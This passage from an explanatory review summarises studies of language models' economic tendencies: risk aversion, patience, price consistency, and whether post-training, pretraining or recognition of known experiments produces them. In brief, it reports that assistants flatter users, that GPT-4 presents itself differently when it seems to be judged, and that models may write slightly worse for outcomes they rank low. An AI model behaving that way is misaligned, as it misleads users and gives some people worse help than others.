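Qwen 3 (8B) and eight other models should take the riskier portfolio. Ministral 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 (8B) are above the break-even point and should take the safer one. A saver who left the choice to a model would therefore get a portfolio that depended on which model she used.

But the two models differ in how firmly they choose. Ignoring any effect of position, their estimated logit scales imply that Qwen 3 (8B) would pick the riskier portfolio about 79% of the time at temperature 1, while Ministral 3 would pick the safer one only about 58% of the time. Ministral 3 also favours whichever option comes first by an average of about 0.38 logits, slightly more than the 0.34 by which its risk aversion favours the safer portfolio in this example. Although it is the most risk-averse model in the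 sample, it would choose the safer portfolio about 67% of the time when that portfolio is listed first and about 49% of the time when the riskier one is.

The wording of the question matters even more. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models with two other prompts. One presented the same numbers more compactly, and the other replaced words such as "options" and "choose" with "comparing" and "select." Ministral 3's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both, well below the break-even point. Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the compact format, which is almost no risk aversion. With either prompt, all seven open models would choose the riskier portfolio in the example, so Qwen and Ministral would no longer disagree.

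The estimates changed less when only the menus changed. The main estimates come from pairs of portfolios that the researchers selected because they reveal the most about β. With randomly drawn pairs, β changed by 12% or less for every open model, although the formula explained only 48% to 71% of the variation in logit gaps, compared with 89% to 98% for the selected pairs. A model's β is therefore a fairly stable summary of its choices for a fixed prompt, but it can change with the prompt.

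To test whether thinking first would reduce these problems, Buchanan and Foster told four of the open models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | β without reasoning | β with reasoning | Position bias without | Position bias with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
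| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

Position bias here is the average amount added to the logit gap in favour of the first option, so a negative number favours the second. It grew in every case, and Qwen's changed direction. After reasoning, the logits responded more strongly to everything, which explains part of the growth, but the bias grew faster than the response to the portfolios. All four models are small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones trained for long reasoning.

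The finding that the models are risk averse still holds, since no estimate in any version of the experiment was negative. The degree of risk aversion does vary, and it determines which portfolio a model chooses when neither is plainly better. Buchanan and Foster could also set the degree by fine-tuning a model towards a chosen β.

### Waiting for a better job

Cook and colleagues also tested a decision that, unlike the one-step portfolio choice, depends on what might happen later. They used a job-search problem that the economist John McCall described in 1970. The prompt casts the model as an unemployed worker who receives a fixed benefit each day and has one job offer. If it accepts, it earns the offered wage every day from then on, and if it refuses, it gets the benefit and a new offer the next day. The prompt also states the average and spread of offers and a fixed daily chance of dying.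 The model answers yes or no.

The best strategy is to set a cut-off, the reservation wage, and accept anything above it. The cut-off satisfies

w* = b + δ / (1 − δ) × G(w*)

where w* is the reservation wage, b is the benefit, and δ is the discount factor, reduced by the chance of dying. G(w*) is the average amount by which a new offer exceeds the cut-off, counting offers below it as zero. The fraction in the middle grows quickly as δ approaches 1, because a patient worker cares about earning the higher wage for a long time.

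For example, suppose that the benefit is $150 a day and that offers average $200 with a standard deviation of $30. The formula then gives these cut-offs:

| Discount factor | Lowest daily wage worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | $160 |
| 0.5 | $177 |
| 0.8 | $199 |
| 0.95 | $223 |
| 0.99 | $244 |

Cook and colleagues worked backwards from each model's choices to a discount factor. They showed the model a range of wage offers, found the wage at which its answers switched from no to yes, and solved for the discount factor that would make that wage the best cut-off. They repeated this for many combinations of benefit, average offer, spread of offers and chance of dying.

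Models sometimes reject a good offer or accept a bad one, so the economists needed a rule for when a cut-off existed at all. They required three things:

1. A cut-off had to describe the answers better than a single rate of acceptance for every wage, after a penalty for the cut-off's extra parameters.
2. The model had to accept more often above the cut-off than below it.
3. The model's answers had to go against the cut-off less than half the time on each side.

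They say the third condition largely reflects their own taste. It is fairly lenient, since a model could refuse 40% of the offers above its cut-off and still pass. Even if a model passes, there might not be a discount factor that matches its choices. If it accepts wages below the unemployment benefit, no amount of impatience can explain that, because the worker would be better off doing nothing.

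Results depended heavily on size, though all eight models were fairly small. Gemma 3, the largest at 27 billion weights, had a valid cut-off nearly every time, and the two Mistral Small models came close. Mistral v0.3, the smallest at 7 billion weights, accepted almost any offer, including many below the benefit. The economists found a cut-off for it in 134 experiments, compared with 1,080 for Gemma 3, and concluded that its behaviour didn't fit the job-search model at all. Phi 4 did better than the two versions of it with extra training in reasoning.

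Where discount factors could be calculated, the averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Cook and colleagues note that this doesn't match estimates for people. The gap is large when each period is a day. At a discount factor of 0.8, $100 in ten days is worth about $11 today, and few people would accept $11 now instead of waiting.

The prompt also tells the worker to maximise lifetime income. Under that instruction, the only reason to prefer money sooner is the chance of dying, so the appropriate discount factor is close to 1 before allowing for death. The instructions determine this choice, unlike the choice of portfolio, so if a model accepts less lifetime income, its implied impatience is more likely to be a failure to solve the problem than a preference.

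The cut-offs also barely changed with the chance of dying, although a worker who might die soon has a reason to accept a lower wage. OLMo 2's moved in the wrong direction. The cut-offs depended mainly on the benefit and the average offer. This looks more like a rule of thumb, that a decent wage is well above the benefit and near the average, than a calculation about the future.

If a discount factor described a stable trait, it should also stay the same when the benefit or the average offer changes. For the same model and story, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, which is large for a number between 0 and 1. Gemma 3's implied discount factor was 0.26 lower when the benefit exceeded the average offer. Raising the benefit by one standard deviation lowered Phi 4's implied discount factor by 0.21, as if more generous support made the worker less patient.

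Many models recognised the problem as McCall's, so the economists wrote two disguised versions. In one, the model owns a financial asset that pays a regular dividend, and buyers offer to replace the dividend with a different regular payment. The payoffs are structured as in the job search. The table gives the implied discount factors for both stories. They come from adding up the published coefficients for a typical case with the benefit below the average offer. Mistral v0.3 has no estimate.

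| Model | Selling an asset | Looking for a job |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Cook and colleagues summarise this as the job-search story making models considerably more patient. That is true of four of the seven models, but OLMo 2 and Phi 4 became much less patient and one model didn't change. The ranking also changes, since OLMo 2 is the most patient model when selling an asset but among the least patient when looking for work. Cook and colleagues suggest that knowledge of McCall's problem makes some models more patient and others less, but they didn't test this separately. A model's patience in one story therefore doesn't predict its patience in the other.

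### Two ways to ask for a price

Some software uses a model to convert a person's stated preferences into dollar amounts, so that a program can compare options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether those amounts agree with one another in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a customer, such as a traveller who mainly wants a short trip and will pay "somewhat more" for one. The description doesn't give a dollar value for an hour, so the model has to estimate it. The study therefore measures how a model judges someone else's preferences, not what it would choose for itself.

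The researchers asked for prices in two ways. In the first, they asked for the most the customer would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. In the second, they showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the customer was indifferent between the two.

The answers to the two questions should be consistent. Suppose a model says that the traveller would pay up to $400 for a slow flight and $500 for a fast one, and that the flights cost $300 and $420. The slow flight leaves her $100 better off and the fast one $80, so the fast flight would have to be $20 cheaper to match. If the model answers the second question by saying that the fast flight could cost $15 more and still match the slow one, its two answers differ by $35 and imply that different flights are better.

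Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers, which removes most of the random variation. They then gave every item the dollar value that best fitted all of the answers. They assumed that a dollar counted the same wherever it appeared, but nothing about why one flight was worth more than another. No set of values could remove the disagreement that remained.

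| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

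The figures are the typical error remaining after the fit, in dollars and as a share of the listed prices. An error of a few percent on a flight would matter little to most people. The hotel errors are much larger, but the hotel test was also harsher. It had only three rooms, rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, at prices from $100 to $1,000, so the fit had three values to adjust. The flight fit had 19, which could hide some inconsistency. The flight and apartment errors may therefore be too small, and the hotel errors are probably a poor guide to ordinary hotel bookings.

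When the two kinds of question were compared directly, in 48 comparisons per model, the answers differed by more than random variation could easily explain in 42% of cases for Qwen 3.6 and 88% for Llama 3.3. Qwen's lower rate probably doesn't mean that it was more consistent, because noisier answers make disagreement harder to detect, and Qwen had the largest errors of the six models on flights and hotels and the third largest on apartments. The two kinds of question clearly favoured different items in one to six of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the most. In those cases, a shopping program built on one kind of question would have recommended a different item from one built on the other.

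Models' answers were less consistent when a comparison was broken into many small steps. Ford and colleagues asked models directly about two flights with different travel times, or two apartments of different sizes, then asked about a chain of intermediate options and added up the answers. For GPT-OSS, the sum differed from the direct answer by about 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16. The gap was larger with 16 steps than with two for every model, although the test covered only four chains.

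Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, who also give different prices when the wording changes, so the models may be no less consistent than the customers they stand in for. Anyone building a program that acts on the models' answers would still need to know which question to trust, and the audit can't show that without answers from the customers.

### Order is steadier than strength

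Choices can be consistent in order but inconsistent in amount. Suppose a model's choices imply that flight X is worth $10 more than Y, Y is worth $10 more than Z, and X is worth $50 more than Z. The rankings contain no cycle, so a dealer could not use them to run a money pump. But the first two comparisons imply that X is worth $20 more than Z, not $50. Economists need only the order to say that a utility function exists, and most of the models do well by that standard. Their choices are less consistent about how much more one option is worth than another.

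How much the order of the options affects a choice depends on how far apart the options are. In an appendix, Buchanan and Foster count how often an open model chose the same position after two portfolios swapped places, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened 14% of the time when one offered more return for more risk, and 42% of the time when the two were equally good by the formula. These results contradict their claim that position bias has no economic consequence because it affects choices only between identical portfolios. The 42% matters little to a user, since either portfolio would do, but the 14% includes choices between different amounts of risk.

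Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people's intransitive choices also occur mostly among options they value almost equally, and that serious violations of transitivity are rare after allowing for random error. A model that contradicts itself only on close calls is therefore inconsistent in much the same way people are.

Estimates of a model's preferences also come from close calls. A choice between a good portfolio and a terrible one reveals almost nothing about risk aversion (β), because cautious and bold choosers would both take the good one. Researchers estimate β from the point at which a model switches from the safe portfolio to the risky one. Likewise, they estimate the discount factor from the wage at which a model starts accepting offers, and a price from the amount at which two options become equally attractive. At these points, a different label, an extra option or new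 wording is enough to change the choice. A model can therefore rank the obvious cases consistently while its estimated risk aversion, patience and prices vary.

A saver could reasonably rely on these models to reject a fund with lower returns and more risk than another. She would have less reason to rely on the amount of risk a model chose for her, unless it gave a similar answer after she reordered the options and reworded the question.

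## Where the tendencies come from

A model may split a pot evenly or avoid a risky portfolio for any of three reasons. It may have learned the habit in pretraining, from what people have written about sharing, saving and gambling. Post-training may have instilled it, since developers reward answers that human raters find helpful, careful and agreeable. Or the model may recognise a famous experiment and repeat its usual result.

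Where a tendency comes from matters for neutrality. If it comes from human text, the weighting in an answer roughly reflects the people who wrote the text, and the developer may not have chosen it. If it comes from post-training, the developer introduced it, perhaps unintentionally. If the model is repeating a known result, the tendency is largely an artefact of the test and may disappear in ordinary work. Only a tendency the developer instilled on purpose could fall under the federal purchasing rule.

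Each source also predicts something different:

| Source | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Human text | The base model already has the tendency, and its answers resemble people's |
| Post-training | The tendency appears or grows between the base and instruct versions of one model |
| Recognition | The tendency fades when the same payoffs come with a new story or new numbers |

### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

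Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models 16 questions from classic psychology experiments. Six concern preferences, such as loss aversion and impatience. The other ten concern beliefs and mostly have a correct answer. One of them tests for the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a coin is due for tails after a run of heads.

A preference question from a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows how the scoring works. In one scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

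Bini and colleagues call that pattern "human-like" and taking the sure option both times "rational." They label everything else "other," including gambling both times, which is odd because someone who enjoys risk could do that without being inconsistent.

The researchers tested three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one, all from 2024 or earlier. They asked every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the number of questions on which each large model gave one kind of answer significantly more than half the time.

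| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The smaller and older models showed less of both patterns. Claude 3 Haiku gave mostly human-like answers to three preference questions and Claude 2 to only one. On beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Flash was mostly rational on five questions and Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Across all four families, the differences in percentage points were:

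| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large models against older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large models against smaller ones | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

As models improved, their beliefs became more accurate and their preferences moved closer to those of ordinary people. The finding about preferences is based on only six questions, though, so one unusual question could shift the average a good deal. Asking each question 100 times adds little information, because the large models usually gave the same answer nearly every time.

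Bini and colleagues suspect that models' preferences became more human-like partly because developers relied more on training with human ratings, and that models' beliefs improved because of larger training data and more computing power. They didn't test these explanations, and their design can't confirm either one. Newer models differ from older ones in training text, architecture and post-training all at once, and all 12 models had already been through post-training.

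This split could also arise because models recognize the problems from their training text. Textbooks explain why the gambler's fallacy is a mistake, so a model that had learned from them would give the right answer. Their accounts of loss aversion, however, mainly report what most people chose. If larger models retain more of their training text, they would become more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences, even if human ratings had no effect on either.

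Two further experiments used material that the models were less likely to have seen. In one, the researchers simulated new random series, showed six models a chart of the first 40 values and asked for forecasts. Each value in a series carried over some fraction of the previous one, and people tend to overestimate that fraction. The three smaller models did too, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got it roughly right when forecasting the next value. No model could have memorised these series, so the larger models' better estimates aren't only due to recall. But the larger models did overestimate the fraction when they forecast five steps ahead, and when the prompt told them what type of process generated the series. Giving people that information doesn't change their forecasts.

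The other experiment concerned preferences, and its result is weaker. The models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching days on the chart were good ones. Bini and colleagues report that larger models depend more on this feature than smaller ones. But on one of their two measures, their coefficients add up to a total effect of about −0.002 for GPT-4, −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.017 for Claude 3 Opus. On this measure, only Claude 3 Opus favoured the same stocks as people. The other two large models still avoided those stocks, though less than their smaller versions did.

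The researchers also tried to correct the biases. Telling the models in one sentence to think like a rational investor raised rational answers by about 4 points on preferences and 3 on beliefs. Telling them in one sentence to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered rational answers on preferences by about 4 points.

Bini and colleagues then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings to the rational-investor prompt and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions related to those findings, rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But another long addition, a four-step procedure for choosing rationally, had no significant effect, so length alone may not explain the drop. Language models continue text, so describing what people usually choose may make a model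 more likely to choose it too, even with a warning attached. Learning about the same findings in training might have a similar effect, although the experiment doesn't test that.

### Models and people in the same games

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) made an early comparison between models and people. They tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and three sizes of Llama 2, in both roles of the ultimatum game, and kept only the six that could work out the payoffs correctly.

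The models' choices generally showed more guilt and less envy than people's. As proposers they offered more than they needed to, and as responders they accepted offers that many people would reject, except for Llama 2 13B, which refused every offer. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a similar check for gambles. The three models that passed a check for delayed payments discounted the future more steeply than people do, much like the models in the later job-search experiment.

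A year later, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They collected 100 answers per decision from each of four models and compared them with existing data on people. Their games included the public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. They also included the bomb risk game, in which a player earns money for each of 100 boxes she opens but loses everything if she opens the one containing the bomb.

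| Decision, compared with people | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | larger | larger | – | larger |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | – | – | – | larger |
| Smallest offer accepted | smaller | – | smaller | smaller |
| Contribution to the common pot | – | larger | – | smaller |
| Risk taken in the bomb game | less | more | less | more |

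A dash means no significant difference. Three of the four models gave more than people did, and three accepted less. The models differed from one another most in how much risk they took, with two taking more than people did and two taking less.

If models copied what people do in these games, they would give and accept about as much as people do. An assistant trained to be agreeable would plausibly give more and demand less, which fits most of these models. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o accepted as little as $1 out of $100 in all 100 tries. But accepting any positive offer is also the textbook answer for a self-interested responder, so whether GPT-4o's choice came from post-training or from game theory can't be told from the game alone.

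An even simpler explanation for some of the answers may be a habit of answering "half". GPT-4o always gave away exactly half in the dictator game. DeepSeek always put half of its money into the common pot and opened half of the 100 boxes. The same habit could look like fairness in the first game, cooperation in the second and indifference to risk in the third, because someone indifferent to risk would also open 50 boxes. Opening 50 gives a 50% chance of keeping the earnings from 50 boxes, which is worth 25 boxes on average, whereas opening 40 is worth 24.

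The answers also changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision when Wang, Yao and colleagues replaced an open question with a list of 21 options. They suggest that the list may lead a model to recall text from its training or reveal the purpose of the experiment.

### Before and after post-training

The most direct way to see what post-training does is to compare a model with itself before and after. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) does this for attitudes to risk. The study began by giving each of 30 chat models $10, any part of which it could stake on an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. The average stake ranged from $0.71 for Llama 2 70B to the full $10 for a small model derived from Baichuan. The bet's average profit is zero, so under the standard theory any risk-averse investor should stake nothing. The amounts therefore rank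 the models roughly but don't measure how risk-averse each one is.

Models that more often refused to describe their attitude to risk also invested less. A model that refused 100 times in 180 tries would be expected to stake about $1.20 less than one that never refused. Post-training typically produces refusals of this kind. The link between refusals and stakes is only a correlation, but it suggests that caution about answering and caution about money may have a common source.

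Ouyang and colleagues then trained three copies of a version of Mistral 7B that they describe as less aligned than ChatGPT. They trained one copy for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, using about 60 example exchanges for each. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines. The researchers trained a fourth copy on all 180 examples, except for a quarter that they kept for checking.

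Before this training, the model mostly called itself risk-neutral. The copy trained on all three aims called itself risk-averse in 98% of its answers. It also staked less than the original model and put less money into a stock fund and more into Treasury notes. It stayed cautious even when the prompt told it to love risk.

The researchers also had the models read companies' earnings calls and predict whether the companies would invest more. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after training on harmlessness and to 0.001 after training on all three aims. The last model predicted almost no increases or decreases.

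If this result holds generally, developers who only wanted to make a model harmless have also made it more cautious about investing. The case resembles Moses's Long Island bridges, except that nobody chose the effect.

The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one small model and fewer than 200 examples. Ouyang and colleagues compared the trained copies with the original but not with a copy trained on the same number of unrelated conversations, so some of the change might come from fine-tuning on a tiny dataset rather than from the examples' content.

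Commercial post-training seems to have a milder effect on the default. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of two models using a 13-question survey that financial planners give to clients, in which a higher score means a greater appetite for risk. They also offered the models pairs of randomly generated lotteries, fitted many utility functions to the choices, and recorded how often the best one predicted new choices.

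| Model | Score with a neutral prompt | Score with a bold prompt | Score with a cautious prompt | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |

Post-training lowered the score under a neutral prompt by 2 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen, and all four scores still fall in the survey's "average" band. This shift towards caution matches the direction of the one in Ouyang's experiment but is far smaller. The larger effects were that the instruct models followed instructions about risk much more closely and that a single formula described their choices better. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the base models were only moderately predictable.

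This suggests that pretraining roughly sets the default level of risk-taking, while post-training makes it more regular and easier to change. Two pairs of small models can't establish that in general. A model that nearly always took the safer lottery would also be easy to predict, so the higher percentages don't necessarily mean that the models weigh risk and return more precisely. The effect of post-training also varies. The best formula predicted 74% of choices for a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, but only 60% for a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

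*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) made a much larger comparison, testing how well models predict what people do in four families of strategic games. Base models predicted better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. They still won about five times as often as they lost when both kinds of model received the same prompt format, which matters because the two expect different formats. This held for plain text and for the chat format, which the base models had not seen in training. In a further set of bargaining and negotiation games, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

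The paper concludes that post-training moves a model from describing what people do towards describing what people think one should do. This fits the models that gave more and demanded less than people. It fits less well with Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human ratings made models' preferences more human-like. Both could still be right, because predicting someone else's move is different from choosing one's own, and ratings could teach a model some human biases while making it worse at predicting how people bargain. But if training on ratings generally made models behave like people, we wouldn't expect it to make them worse at predicting people this consistently.

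Cook and colleagues think a habit of giving socially desirable answers is probably a side effect of post-training. They cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone was judging its answers. They also cite Sharma and colleagues (2025), who found that five leading assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that human raters sometimes preferred an agreeable answer to a correct one. Training on such ratings rewards agreeableness, even if the developer doesn't intend it. This could explain why models make generous offers, such as an even split, in games where the user is the other player. It is a weaker explanation for the behavior of Mistral Small 3.2, which offered more to an anonymous "Player B" than to the user.

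*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning by taking two models with different patterns of bias and fine-tuning each on the other's instruction data. If the biases follow the data, fine-tuning caused them, and if they stay with the model, pretraining did. The study also repeats the training with different random seeds to see how much the biases vary by chance. It concludes that pretraining creates the biases and fine-tuning only adjusts them. The study covers biases in reasoning and decisions, not how a model weighs fairness against profit, but the same swap would work for that question.

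There is little doubt that further training can deliberately create an economic tendency. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose risk aversion β was originally 0.0091, towards two targets. On portfolios that the model hadn't seen in training, its estimated β was 0.000087 for the target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for the target of 0.0045. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training on written constitutions, which describe the character a model should have, changed measures of risk attitude far more than simpler kinds of fine-tuning. These results show that post-training can change a model's tendencies, but not how much it contributes to the default tendencies of released models.

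### Recognising the experiment

The clearest sign that models recognize known experiments is Phi 4's mistake in the dictator game, when it justified a generous offer by what is "commonly accepted" in the ultimatum game. The stated rules gave it no reason to mention the ultimatum game, so Phi 4 seems to have matched the prompt to that better-known experiment and carried over its result.

But recognising the game can't by itself explain the offers. When Cook and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to explain itself, it also cited the academic literature, but chose the theory that a rational player offers as little as possible. Phi 4, when they pressed it, defended its departure from that strategy as closer to human behaviour. Economists have published both the theoretical prediction and the contrary findings about people, so recognising the game doesn't determine which one a model follows. Some difference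 between the models other than knowledge of the literature led Phi 4 to follow the findings and Gemma 3 the theory.

Other researchers have also seen models recognise games. Cook and colleagues describe a study by Lorè and Heydari (2024) in which models played social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in several settings. The more advanced models often identified the type of game and recalled the theoretically correct strategy.

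Disguising a game so that models don't recognise it should weaken this effect, but the results were mixed. Most offers fell in the disguised dictator game, as we would expect if the even split came partly from the literature. The disguised job search made some models more patient and others less. If recognition had pulled every model towards the same textbook answer, removing it should have moved them all in the same direction.

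Recognition explains risk aversion less well. The researchers chose or generated the numbers in Buchanan and Foster's portfolios and Wang, Li and Chen's lotteries for their studies, so no model could have memorised an answer to most of them. All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models were still risk-averse. However, a model could recognise the general type of question and apply the finance textbook rule that more risk requires a higher return.

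Researchers disagree about what to do. Some, including Gao and colleagues (2024), use less common games or retell classic ones so that models are less likely to recognise them. Gui and Toubia (2023) instead argue for telling the model how the experiment varies. They worry that a model that isn't told this will infer other differences, and that these inferences will affect its choices. The 29-point drop in Bini's experiment is a reason for care with their approach, since it shows that text about an experiment can change the choices a researcher wants to measure. But Bini and colleagues gave the models an experiment's findings, while Gui and Toubia would disclose only its design.

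### Why the sources are hard to separate

The three sources overlap. A model can recognise an experiment only if its training text described it, and post-training may influence whether it then answers like the subjects or like the economist who wrote about them. The studies also tend to vary several things at once. Larger models are usually trained on more text, recognise more experiments and receive more elaborate post-training, so any of the three sources could explain a change with size.

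Researchers could test where the tendency comes from by combining two existing designs, giving the base and instruct versions of one model both the plain dictator game and a disguised one. If the base model offered half in both games, the tendency would most likely come from human text. If only the instruct model did so, it would most likely come from post-training. If both versions offered half in the plain game but much less in the disguised one, that would suggest they recognised the plain game, unless people also gave less in the disguised one.

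This test has practical obstacles. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* notes that base models often don't produce a usable answer unless the prompt has a fixed structure. The structure itself may affect the choice. Outside researchers don't have the base versions of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude, so only the developers could run the test on those models.

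## Whether measured tendencies affect the work a model does

A model's tendency matters to a user only if it changes the model's output, which could happen in two ways. Suppose a model ranks a malaria charity above an opera house. If a user asks which of the two to give to, the ranking may decide the answer. If she instead asks for a grant application and mentions that the money will go to the opera house, the model doesn't have to choose between them, but it might still write a worse application than it would have written for the charity.

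People's values tend to affect both what they choose and how hard they work. A fundraiser who cares about malaria will recommend a malaria charity and may also stay late to finish its paperwork. For language models, there is good evidence that tendencies determine choices, but the evidence that they affect effort is weak, and most results are negative.

### Writing for an outcome the model prefers

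Forced choices like those in *Utility Engineering* show that a model ranks outcomes. They don't show that it would do anything to bring about the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four steps:

1. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers fitted scores to its answers. The outcomes were either policies or lives saved, with the lives varying by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the scores predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.
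2. The model then entered a writing contest. The prompt told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third.
3. The model wrote a persuasive essay, a grant abstract, a report on the causes of a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese into English.
4. Three other models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes. They could declare a tie.

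The two prompts could promise very different outcomes. For GPT-5.4 mini, one might promise to save 60 people and the other a single cockroach. The table shows how often text written under the first condition beat text written under the second, excluding ties.

| First condition | Second condition | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
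| Outcome the model ranks high | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote about equally well whichever outcome was at stake. The first row covers 8,400 comparisons, but the judges called 4,535 of them ties, so the 51.2% is calculated from only the remaining 3,865. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the figure closer to 50%.

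This is reassuring about some of the stranger rankings. In *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, Ackerman reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan African countries far above people from Western Europe. If the models' effort followed that ranking, the quality of the grant proposals they wrote for an aid group would depend on where the group worked, and the group would have no way of knowing.

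### Why the controls matter

The experiment could have detected an improvement from the high-ranked outcomes, because the plea for effort shows that the judges could recognize better writing and that the models had room to improve. The plea improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, compared with the same children's hospital prompt that the high-ranked outcomes failed to beat. It also made failure reports about 66 words longer, whereas changing only the outcome, from a low-ranked one to a high-ranked one, added fewer than two.

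The results for harmful causes show that the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor. These causes, which included research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, made the writing worse even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, which won only 29.9% of comparisons against abstracts with no sponsor.

The intervals also imply that high-ranked outcomes would win at most about 54% of the time overall, 4 points above chance, compared with 27 points for the plea to try harder. The experiment gives weaker evidence about any single model on any single task. Each combination averaged only about 138 comparisons with a winner, and high-ranked outcomes would have needed to win about 63% of them to pass the researchers' corrected test.

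### What the experiment leaves open

The results for harmful causes are harder to interpret than Zhou and Ackerman suggest. They treat these causes as a cue separate from the model's own ranking, because they picked ones that developers had probably trained models to reject. But a model that rejects bioweapons research would presumably also rank it last. If so, the experiment shows that models write worse for outcomes they rank very low, though not better for those they rank high.

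Consistent with this reading, the higher-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the widest gap in scores. Ackerman's post attributes this to the policy pairs, where models seemed to write worse for policies near the bottom of their ranking. For most of the models, those policies included a national ban on abortion. Someone campaigning for such a ban might therefore get slightly worse help, although a single group of pairs is weak evidence for that.

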